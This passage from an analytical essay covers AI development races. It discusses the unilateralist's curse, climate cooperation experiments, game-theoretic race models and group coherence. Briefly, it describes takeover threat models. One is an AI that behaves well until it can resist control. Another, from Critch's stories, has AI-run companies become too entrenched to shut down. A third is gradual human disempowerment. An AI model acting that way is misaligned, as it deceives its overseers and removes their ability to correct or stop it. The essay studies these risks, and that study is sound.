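The same arithmetic applies when any member can block a step. If a beneficial treaty takes effect only if all ten member states ratify it, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the treaty fails 65 per cent of the time. This is a weakest-link game because one state's honest mistake is enough to block the treaty.

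Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members pool their evidence, or hold a vote and accept the result. A member who cannot consult the others can reason that her choice matters only if all of them have declined to act, which is itself evidence against acting. In one version of their model, the only person able to act should do so if she estimates any benefit at all. If three others could also act, she should act only if her estimate exceeds the size of a typical error. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse therefore affects people who take their own estimates at face value, rather than agents of every kind.

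A more basic objection is that people acting alone have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this objection, using Bostrom and colleagues' own concession that history may not support their case for conformity. They reply that people may remember the successes better, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of it. But a good average record gives little reassurance when a single mistake could be irreversible.

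The 65 per cent figure needs two adjustments before it can be applied to AI. First, AI developers read the same research and hire one another's staff, so their errors are not independent. If all ten judged alike, the chance that any of them acted would be 10 per cent. Second, Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who think a project harmful may never acquire the means to carry it out, so those able to build advanced AI may be unusually optimistic about it. If each of the ten had a 20 per cent chance of misjudging the danger, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one went ahead would be 89 per cent.

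### Groups that must reach a target

Experimenters have had small groups play games of this kind, usually with climate change in mind. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) formed groups of six and gave each player €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, an average of €20 per player, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, the players lost the rest of their money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group. They knew this probability from the start.

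Five of the ten groups facing a 90 per cent risk reached the target, and the others only just missed it. One of the ten groups at 50 per cent succeeded, and none of those at 10 per cent did.

A player who pays a fair share in a successful group keeps €20 for certain. One who pays nothing in a group that fails keeps, on average, €4 at a 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. The groups facing a 10 per cent risk therefore had good reason not to meet the target, and their result was not a coordination failure. The result at 90 per cent was a coordination failure, because half the groups missed an outcome that every member would have preferred. A group that does not act against a danger may be badly organised, or it may think the danger too small to be worth preventing.

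Players in that experiment knew exactly how much they had to raise. In 2012 the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg reported that cooperation collapsed when players were unsure of that amount, but that uncertainty about the size of the loss made no difference. Their 2014 paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, measured how uncertain a group could be about the amount and still cooperate.

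They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150. Others knew only that it lay in a range centred on 150, with every value equally likely. Before choosing, each player proposed a total for the group and made a non-binding pledge of their own contribution.

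Barrett and Dannenberg used these numbers to work out where cooperation should break down. A €1 chip costs its buyer €0.95, because €0.05 comes back. If the others are doing their share and the threshold lies somewhere in a range of ten chips, one more chip cuts the risk of losing €15 by a tenth, which is worth €1.50. In a range of twenty chips, it is worth only €0.75, which is less than it costs. The dividing line is a range of 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. The players face something like a stag hunt in narrower ranges and a prisoner's dilemma in wider ones.

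| Threshold | Value of one more chip | Groups (of 10) sure to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150, known | – | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 | 18% |

The six other groups in the range from 145 to 155 had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the loss, but every group facing 140 to 160 suffered it. All the groups had the same expected threshold and stakes, and full cooperation would have left all of them better off. The results fit the calculation well, though players in the wider ranges did contribute something, when purely self-interested players would be expected to contribute nothing.

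### Talk, warnings and penalties

The last column of the table suggests that pledges are only as reliable as the incentives to keep them. When players knew the threshold, 98 per cent kept their pledges, but the same kind of pledge was a very poor guide to behaviour when the range of possible thresholds was wide.

When players know the target, communication can help them recover from a bad start. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment in which a computer made three of six players pay the maximum for the first three rounds and the other three pay nothing. Once they were free to choose, the players who had kept their money still paid less. In other groups, players could announce non-binding pledges in the fourth and seventh rounds, and many more of these groups reached the target.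 The pledges let the richer players signal that they would make up the difference, and the poorer players were willing to believe them.

Hurlstone and colleagues' own experiment tested whether a warning can help a group that starts out unsure of the threshold. Each group had six people, with $40 each, and played ten rounds. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

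Groups that knew the threshold had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42 per cent for groups that neither knew it nor received a warning. Groups given the vaguer warning did no better, with a 38 per cent chance. The sharper warning raised the chance to 61 per cent, but with ten groups in each condition this difference could be due to luck. There is stronger evidence that the sharper warning raised contributions, which averaged $124 per group, compared with $101 for groups without a warning.

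The 42 per cent is mostly not a coordination failure, because complete safety would have cost the groups every dollar they had, while losing groups forfeited only 90 per cent of what their members had left. Hurlstone and colleagues calculate that a group seeking the best average result for its members would have paid in about $107 and accepted a 44 per cent chance of success. The groups came close to that, although purely self-interested members would have been expected to pay in only about $11 in total. The groups with the sharper warning are a better example of failure, because only two of the ten paid the $132, or $22 a head, that would have bought complete safety.

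Penalties are the other possible remedy. Irwin, in *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, a 2008 background paper for the World Bank, concludes that cooperation improves if cooperators can punish defectors while still cooperating themselves. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, the only way to punish a defector is to defect as well, which harms everyone who has cooperated. In an AI race, defecting would also add to the danger, so a state that wanted to punish a racer would need a separate means, such as trade restrictions. Irwin also recommends better and faster public information about who is cooperating.

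### An experiment framed as an AI race

None of the climate games has a winner, but the race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) does. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 338 people online, paired them and had each play a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points per round. Against a Safe rival it earned 2.4, compared with 1 for Safe, and against an Unsafe rival it earned 2, compared with 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level.

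A company that won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the pair.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that players' general appetite for risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held, and players often chose Unsafe even at 90 per cent. The rules may partly explain this. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chose Safe, a player could win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe once, at a risk of only 10 per cent even when the maximum was 90.

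The rival's previous choice mattered more. When the race was level and a player had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of switching to Unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, those who were further behind chose Unsafe more often, but this pattern was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

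Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI that escaped human control would harm careful developers too. The experiment therefore supports the modest claim that people in a race tend to take risks when a rival does. Formal models of such races make stronger predictions about when developers give up safety.

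### From small stakes to AI

The players in these experiments were mostly students and volunteers with a few dozen euros or dollars at stake. They did not know one another's names and had at most a few minutes to come to an understanding. Governments and companies can negotiate for months, send inspectors and write contracts, though their leaders also answer to voters or shareholders who may want them to win. The laboratory success rates are therefore a poor guide to how often states would succeed. The comparisons between groups are more useful because the experimenters changed only one condition. They show that similar people with the same money at stake can cooperate well or badly depending on what they know about the danger.

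Anna Dreber, a researcher then at Harvard, told the news agency IPS that the groups that failed in Milinski's experiment could get better at reaching the goal if they played again. Humanity will not have that chance if Yudkowsky is right that it gets only one critical try at aligning a superintelligence.

The result about unknown thresholds is the most relevant to AI, because nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people can no longer control it. Suppose every other developer has stopped, and one is deciding whether to make its next system a step more capable. If the threshold is equally likely to be at any of the next hundred steps, this step carries a 1 per cent risk. The developer will hold back only if it thinks the disaster would be more than a hundred times as bad as the step is good. If the threshold were equally likely to be at any of the next ten steps, the developer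 would hold back if it thought the disaster more than ten times as bad as the step is good.

Ruin is a much greater loss than €15, which favours restraint. Someone who expects to die in the disaster might refuse even a small risk, so AI developers could tolerate more uncertainty than Barrett and Dannenberg's students before cooperation broke down. But their restraint also depends on how likely they think it is that a point of no return exists. Suppose the next step carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster if there is such a point. A developer who thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that there is one will put the risk at 0.1 per cent, and will hold back only if the disaster would be at least a thousand times as bad as the step is good.

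Experience may not settle in time whether there is a point of no return. After fifty steps without disaster, that developer could reasonably lower its estimate of the chance that one exists from 10 per cent to about 5. Yet the next step would be no safer than the first, because if the point exists, it must lie within the fifty steps that remain. A developer who takes a good record as proof of safety will grow more confident while the risk per step stays about the same.

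Tests that detect dangerous abilities in AI systems could serve as the early warnings do in the climate games. Climate Central has reported that Barrett doubts scientists can ever locate climate thresholds precisely enough for fear alone to keep countries cooperating, and researchers may do no better with AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such tests lose much of their value if developers cannot stop when a system fails one. The experiments suggest that stopping may also depend on the tests, since a group may be able to agree to stop only once it knows roughly where the danger lies. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, even if a warning had halved the widest range, from 100 chips to 50, each extra chip would still have been worth only €0.30, less than a third of what it cost.

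## Why rivals in a race give up safety

According to premise 2, safety work takes a developer enough time or effort to put it behind its rivals. Most formal models of technology races assume this, so they cannot show that it is true. They do show how much safety rivals would give up as a result, and what would make them give up more.

### The basic model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

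The result is worth 1 to a team if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, which is a lot if capabilities range from 0 to 1 but not much if they range from 0 to 10.

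The simplest case is one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then face the same choice, so in equilibrium (where no team would gain by changing its choice alone) they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

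*s* = µ/(*en*),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team's expected utility is 0.25. If both had chosen full safety, their chances of winning would have been the same and each team's expected utility would have been 0.5. With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time and so bears only a fifth of the harm from its own recklessness. The safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 per cent.

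When every team knows every team's capability, the leader takes as much care as its lead allows. If its lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, it can choose a safety level as high as 0.6, the lead divided by the enmity. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, and winning would then be worth slightly less than 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3, so the runner-up has no reason to try.

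The table gives the risk of disaster that follows from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. For example, if µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

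In the model, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Companies now know more, because they see their rivals release competing models every few weeks.

### Luck, secrecy and bluff

In that model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck by adding a parameter that sets how decisive a small lead is. When luck matters more, rivals gain less by cutting corners, and the risk usually falls.

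Luck also changes how information affects safety. Rivals who can see each other's capabilities may cut fewer corners if they are far apart and more if they are close. In one example, with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only if decisiveness is above 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time and a lead of 0.5 about 95 per cent. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that states take less care if the loser's work can cause the disaster too, since each then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. This case probably fits AI better than one in which only the winner's work is dangerous.

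They use the Cold War to illustrate the effects of information. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. On their reading, the United States raced because it couldn't see its rival's real position. But it built most of its missiles after learning that it was ahead, reaching more than 1,000 by 1965, and fear of being behind cannot explain that part of the build-up.

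### Restraint without an agreement

In both models the rivals choose their safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than a firm's top speed. Whenever the best AI is more advanced than safety research can handle, a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows with its own progress and shrinks with its rival's.

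Suppose that a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit by 20 per cent a year, that its rival's lowers it by 10 per cent, and that safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm. A firm that breaks away from the safe pace then adds 10 percentage points a year to its growth. If both break away, each loses 5 of those points to the other. If the yearly risk of disaster from going beyond the safe pace is constant, the results are as follows:

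- **Below 5 per cent:** the firms race.
- **Between 5 and 10 per cent:** both would be better off at the safe pace, but each prefers to race if the other does. This is a stag hunt.
- **Above 10 per cent:** it no longer pays to race all the time, even against a rival that does, and the firms can keep to the safe pace.

When the risk is below 5 per cent, both firms make more money by racing together than by holding back together, so an agreement between them would not help. The coordination failure is between the firms and everyone else, because a disaster in this model costs a firm only its profits. A yearly risk of 4 per cent adds up to about one in three over ten years. Shareholders might accept that for faster growth, but the public would have little reason to. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier if they counted any of the loss to others, and a law could make them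 count it.

Secrecy undermines restraint in the middle range. If firms see each other's progress only when a model comes out, one can build up a lead before the other responds. With the figures above and a discount rate of 15 per cent a year, firms facing a 6 per cent risk can sustain the safe pace only if neither can hide its progress for more than about two years. At 8 per cent, the limit is about eight years. So openness matters most when the danger is only just great enough to justify holding back.

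Armstrong and colleagues found that information made a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model could not respond to what they later saw. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm holds back because its rival would notice if it started racing and would then race too. Openness is therefore more useful while rivals still have time to react.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply a similar analysis to two states choosing between racing and a moratorium. In their model, a state that pauses loses speed but can still win safely later, while a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes all and there is little technological uncertainty, their formulas imply that a joint pause is stable when a disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. A state would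 pause against a racing rival only if a disaster were at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between those values, each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also concludes that adding cumulative existential risk to a race could create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel and colleagues cite polls, experts' statements and new government institutes to argue that states increasingly see the danger as serious. These are signs of concern, but they don't show that any government considers disaster more than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

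### When safer technology or a longer lead backfires

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, show that better safety research can do harm. In their model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. Each can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Using the powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states.

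In one example, enmity is low and one state starts ahead. If the powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, both states can hold off at first. If the chance is below about 17 per cent, both use it immediately. Safety research that cut that chance from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore raise the total risk. Further improvements would then lower the total risk, because the states would already be using the powerful version. When enmity is high, states are more willing to use it anyway, so safety research is more likely to help.

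In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, faster safety research makes restraint easier. If safety research advanced at 80 per cent of racing speed instead of half, the thresholds of 5 and 10 per cent would fall to 2 and 4, because a firm that kept to the safe pace would give up less growth. Safety research thus reduces the risk in a race if it reduces what firms lose by being cautious, but it can increase the risk if it only makes recklessness less dangerous.

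A longer lead can also lower or raise the risk. Stafford and colleagues find that a state that has fallen behind usually waits if enmity is moderate or its technology is too poor to win, so a gap is then safer than a close race. But if the state fears defeat enough and has a fair chance of winning with its current technology, it gambles. Catching up would then lower the risk.

The formulas of Roussel and colleagues show both effects. Under the same assumptions as before, a state that would win an equal race 95 per cent of the time does better to pause whatever its rival does. The rival will join the pause only if a disaster is at least 3.9 times as bad as victory is good, compared with 1.6 times when the two are equal, so a long lead makes a joint moratorium harder to achieve. But if the weaker state races alone, it wins only about 19 per cent of the time, and the risk of disaster is about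 3 per cent, compared with 15 per cent when both race.

### Should a responsible leader stay ahead?

That result gives some support to people who want the most careful developer, or the most democratic country, to keep its lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. Staying at the front could also help with safety, because alignment researchers may need the most capable systems to study and to use as assistants, and a developer with a comfortable lead can give up some of it to take precautions. If the careful developers stopped, others would remain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety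 concerns.

Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, give an example in which a state would still choose to build superintelligence. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it goes ahead. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. But if inspections cut China's chance of building it to 5 per cent, the United States would do better to hold back.

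One argument against racing starts from the decisive military advantage that racers expect from superintelligence. A rival that expected the same advantage would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the project was complete. Secrecy would not solve the problem. If the rival's spies can steal the technology, the rival keeps up, and if they can't, it has more reason to attack.

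A decisive advantage also implies very fast progress, because slow progress would give others time to catch up or intervene. Fast progress leaves little time to develop methods of control, and a system able to defeat the world's armies would be the worst one to lose control of. Even if its makers kept control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions. That last danger may do little to deter a race, because the people deciding whether to race could be the ones who gain the power.

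Alignment researchers need capable AI systems to work with, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the claim that a race therefore helps them. Researchers also need time with each system, and if racing doubles the speed of development, they have only half as long with each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. They would have done less safety work by the time AI reached each level of capability. Competition would also draw people and computing power away from safety.

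They also think that dominance may depend on the size of the lead. An AI at level 30 might give a decisive advantage over rivals at level 15 but not over rivals at level 29. Theft would make a long lead hard to keep. They put AI companies' security in 2025 at about two or three on a scale of one to five, where five means being able to stop the best-resourced states.

The lead a country needs for dominance affects how both sides behave. If being one step ahead is enough, coming second is a catastrophe, which is the strongest reason to race. But then a rival one step behind has every reason to steal, gamble or attack. If dominance takes a long lead, a country can survive finishing a few months behind and has much less reason to hurry.

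The self-defeating-race argument is therefore strong against a crash programme aimed at military dominance, but weaker against a developer that already has a lead and uses it to take more care. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general technological advantage. The argument also depends on what the racers assume. A government that thinks the advantage would be large but not decisive, and that loss of control is very unlikely, can accept the whole argument and still compete.

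### Does safety slow a developer down?

Some safety work pays for itself. Training chatbots on human ratings began partly as alignment research, and it made the chatbots more useful and easier to sell. A business that wants an AI agent to handle its accounts will pay for one that follows instructions and doesn't invent figures.

Customers can also punish carelessness. In the model of *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a developer that skips precautions works faster and takes a larger share of the market, but sells nothing if it is found out. Suppose two careful developers would split a market worth 100 equally and spend 5 each on safety, leaving each with 45. A developer that skipped these precautions would take 60 if nobody noticed. Caution is then more profitable if the chance of being found out is above 25 per cent. Liability also discourages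 carelessness by making a careless developer pay for the harm it causes.

These incentives are strongest against failures that customers or courts can see and that happen often enough to affect a company's profits. They are weak against ruin, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and nobody could sue it after human extinction. An AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist control would also please its customers until then.

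For premise 2 to support the argument, work aimed at such dangers must slow a developer down. Testing a finished model for dangerous abilities delays its release, and the delay grows if the tests find something. Studying a system's inner workings takes researchers and chips that could have gone into the next system. A developer is set back most when it finds a problem it can't fix and has to stop. Premise 2 is therefore false of much everyday safety work but plausible for the precautions that matter most to the default-ruin view. How much those precautions would slow a developer down depends on how hard alignment turns out to be.

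Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, hopes to change these incentives through what it calls a "race to the top". Its leaders argue that if a leading AI company shows it can be careful and still succeed commercially, customers, employees and regulators will press its rivals to adopt the same practices. Their usual example is the company's 2023 policy of requiring stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within a year.

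Critics object that another strong competitor intensifies the race. It attracts investment, gives its rivals a reason to hurry, and must stay near the front to have any influence, which limits how careful it can be. In the basic model, two teams with an enmity of 1, a µ of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities face a 50 per cent risk. If a third team joins and behaves like the others, the risk rises to 67 per cent. If it always chooses full safety and the others don't react, the risk falls only to 48 per cent, because the careful team wins just 4 per cent of the time. A careful newcomer therefore does little good by competing, and has to make its rivals more careful to justify the danger of joining the race.

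Whether a leading firm gains by slowing down depends on how its rival responds. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh, a firm with a small lead has an expected payoff of 0.345 if it races throughout. If it slows to the safe pace until its rival catches up, its expected payoff is 0.340 if the rival then races on and, by their formulas, about 0.370 if the rival keeps to the safe pace too. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the rival is more than about 17 per cent likely to do the same. Setting an example can be worthwhile, but only if the leader actually slows down and its rival can see that it has.

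## Whether a species can act as one agent

In the models of technology races, each company or state is a single agent with settled aims. According to Premise 3, humanity as a whole is not such an agent. This may be because people do not keep agreements, which is a failure of coordination, or because humanity lacks coherence, the capacity of a group to hold consistent aims over time and act on them as a single agent would. A group can coordinate perfectly and still be incoherent. For example, the parties in a coalition government might keep every promise to one another, yet build a railway one year and tear it up the next.

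### Groups without consistent aims

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that majority voting can give a group circular preferences even if no member's preferences are circular. Suppose three governments decide by majority vote how to treat superintelligence, and rank the options as follows.

| Government | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ban | Licensing | No limits |
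| B | Licensing | No limits | Ban |
| C | No limits | Ban | Licensing |

Government C prefers a ban to licensing because it expects its rivals to get all the licences. Two of the three governments prefer a ban to licensing, two prefer licensing to no limits, and two prefer no limits to a ban, so whichever policy they adopt, a majority would rather have another. If they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the policy. Even if all three governments obey every vote, the group will have no consistent aim.

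If every ranking is equally likely, three voters with three options produce such a cycle one time in eighteen. Cycles can't occur if everyone places the options on the same scale from strict to lax and prefers those closer to their own favourite. Government C doesn't meet this condition because it ranks the middle option last.

A group's judgements can also be inconsistent. Suppose a three-member safety board has agreed to pause an AI project if and only if the system has dangerous abilities and its safeguards could fail.

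| Member | Dangerous abilities? | Could safeguards fail? | Pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts both reasons for a pause but rejects the pause. This is called a "discursive dilemma", and it can also arise under procedures other than majority voting. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can guarantee consistent judgements if it allows members to hold any consistent views, treats all members alike, and settles every question by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that question. The board can avoid this inconsistency by voting on the two reasons and deducing the conclusion, but it would then pause the project against the wishes of two of its three members. So a group can make itself coherent, but its members must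 sometimes accept decisions that most of them oppose.

Short time horizons make it harder to stay consistent over the years. Suppose each government gives half weight to costs and benefits that fall after its term. A safety programme costs 10 and later brings benefits of 16. Starting it now is worth −10 + 8, or −2, to the government in office. Leaving it to the next government is worth −5 + 8, or 3. Every government therefore wants the programme to start next term, and it never starts.

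Joint restraint on AI requires much less agreement than acting as a single agent in everything. Governments would have to maintain a common position on AI until alignment is solved, but could still disagree about everything else.

### Competition with nobody in charge

Some competition forces people to give up other things they value in order to keep up. Alexander called this Moloch, after a god to whom parents supposedly sacrificed their children. Everyone ends up in the same relative position as before, but without what they gave up. In one of his examples, both parents take jobs to afford a house near a good school. Once most families do this, house prices rise, and the second income no longer gets anyone closer to the school.

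Alexander recognised some limits on the process. Spare resources let people keep things they value for a while, physical facts can make cruelty inefficient, firms often compete to give customers what they want, and people coordinate. But like Bostrom, he doubted that one country could suppress competition at home without losing to foreign rivals.

The reply *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100 per cent selfish, and that his pessimism might not hold if they were 95 per cent selfish. But whether a little kindness is enough depends on how fierce the competition is. A baker whose profits are 10 per cent of sales can spend 5 per cent of sales on better wages and stay in business, but one whose profits are 2 per cent can't. Most real competition leaves some room for kindness, because customers are loyal and rivals are slow to copy.

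In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) applied this kind of thinking to AI. In his "Production Web" story, companies adopt software that manages their staff better than human managers do, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, too quickly for regulators to follow. People enjoy plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, their factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

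Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves to keep up, with the same ending each time. He calls this kind of sequence a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one member away. Likewise, making one company's AI safe might achieve less than changing the conditions all the companies compete under.

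Christiano replied that good alignment would largely prevent the disasters in these stories. In the Production Web, even the shareholders end up with nothing, which no shareholder would choose. He argued that people in the story accept poorly aligned systems because these are more capable, and that progress in alignment would make that trade less tempting. Critch answered that companies will release AI once it is reliable enough to give them a competitive advantage, and that this is a lower standard than humanity's survival requires. He thought the problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment, which calls for progress in both cooperation and alignment.

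Christiano is right about the Production Web, because Critch stipulates that training has left the companies with opaque objectives of their own. Another of Critch's stories depends less on bad objectives. Two countries deter each other with systems that automatically retaliate by annihilating the other side, one system malfunctions, and everyone dies. This could happen even if both systems had exactly the aims their owners gave them. Better engineering would make the accident less likely, but so would an agreement not to automate retaliation.

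### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control even if each AI system does what its operator asks. Economies and states serve people partly because they need people. About 60 per cent of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can strike, refuse orders or rebel. If AI does all this work, people lose the leverage that comes from being needed. Governments that live on oil revenue already depend less on taxing their citizens, and so have less reason to listen to them.

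Competition between companies and between states drives the change. A company that insists on close human oversight makes decisions more slowly than one that doesn't, and a state that keeps people in charge of its defence or administration may fall behind its neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues expect those that resist the change to eventually lose their place to those that don't.

They also argue that fixing the problem in one area can move it to another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This prevents poverty, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The outcome could be milder or worse, and either version would be ruin if it were permanent. In the milder one, people stay rich but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to meet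 basic needs.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. These accounts include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as political movements, changing attitudes and open conflict. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. A false rumour can start a run that ruins a bank. Fear of advanced AI could likewise cause social upheaval before the AI exists, which Jedlička calls a social singularity.

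Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, making it harder to organise. This doesn't show that resistance would fail. Strikes and tax revolts work while employers and governments still need people, so the outcome may depend on whether people act before they lose that leverage. Jedlička's objection is a reason to think people are less likely to lose power smoothly, but the conflicts he expects could also be dangerous.

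### Three ways to stop the process

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were less well fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming, though no one chose this for humanity as a whole.

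Assadi thinks that any of three conditions could prevent such a future:

- **World government:** one authority could forbid practices that give a competitive advantage but that people do not want.
- **Strong multilateral coordination:** states or other actors could enforce a common rule without a central government.
- **Strong defensive advantage:** a community that nobody could conquer could ignore its competitors, as the Andaman islanders could before ships reached them.

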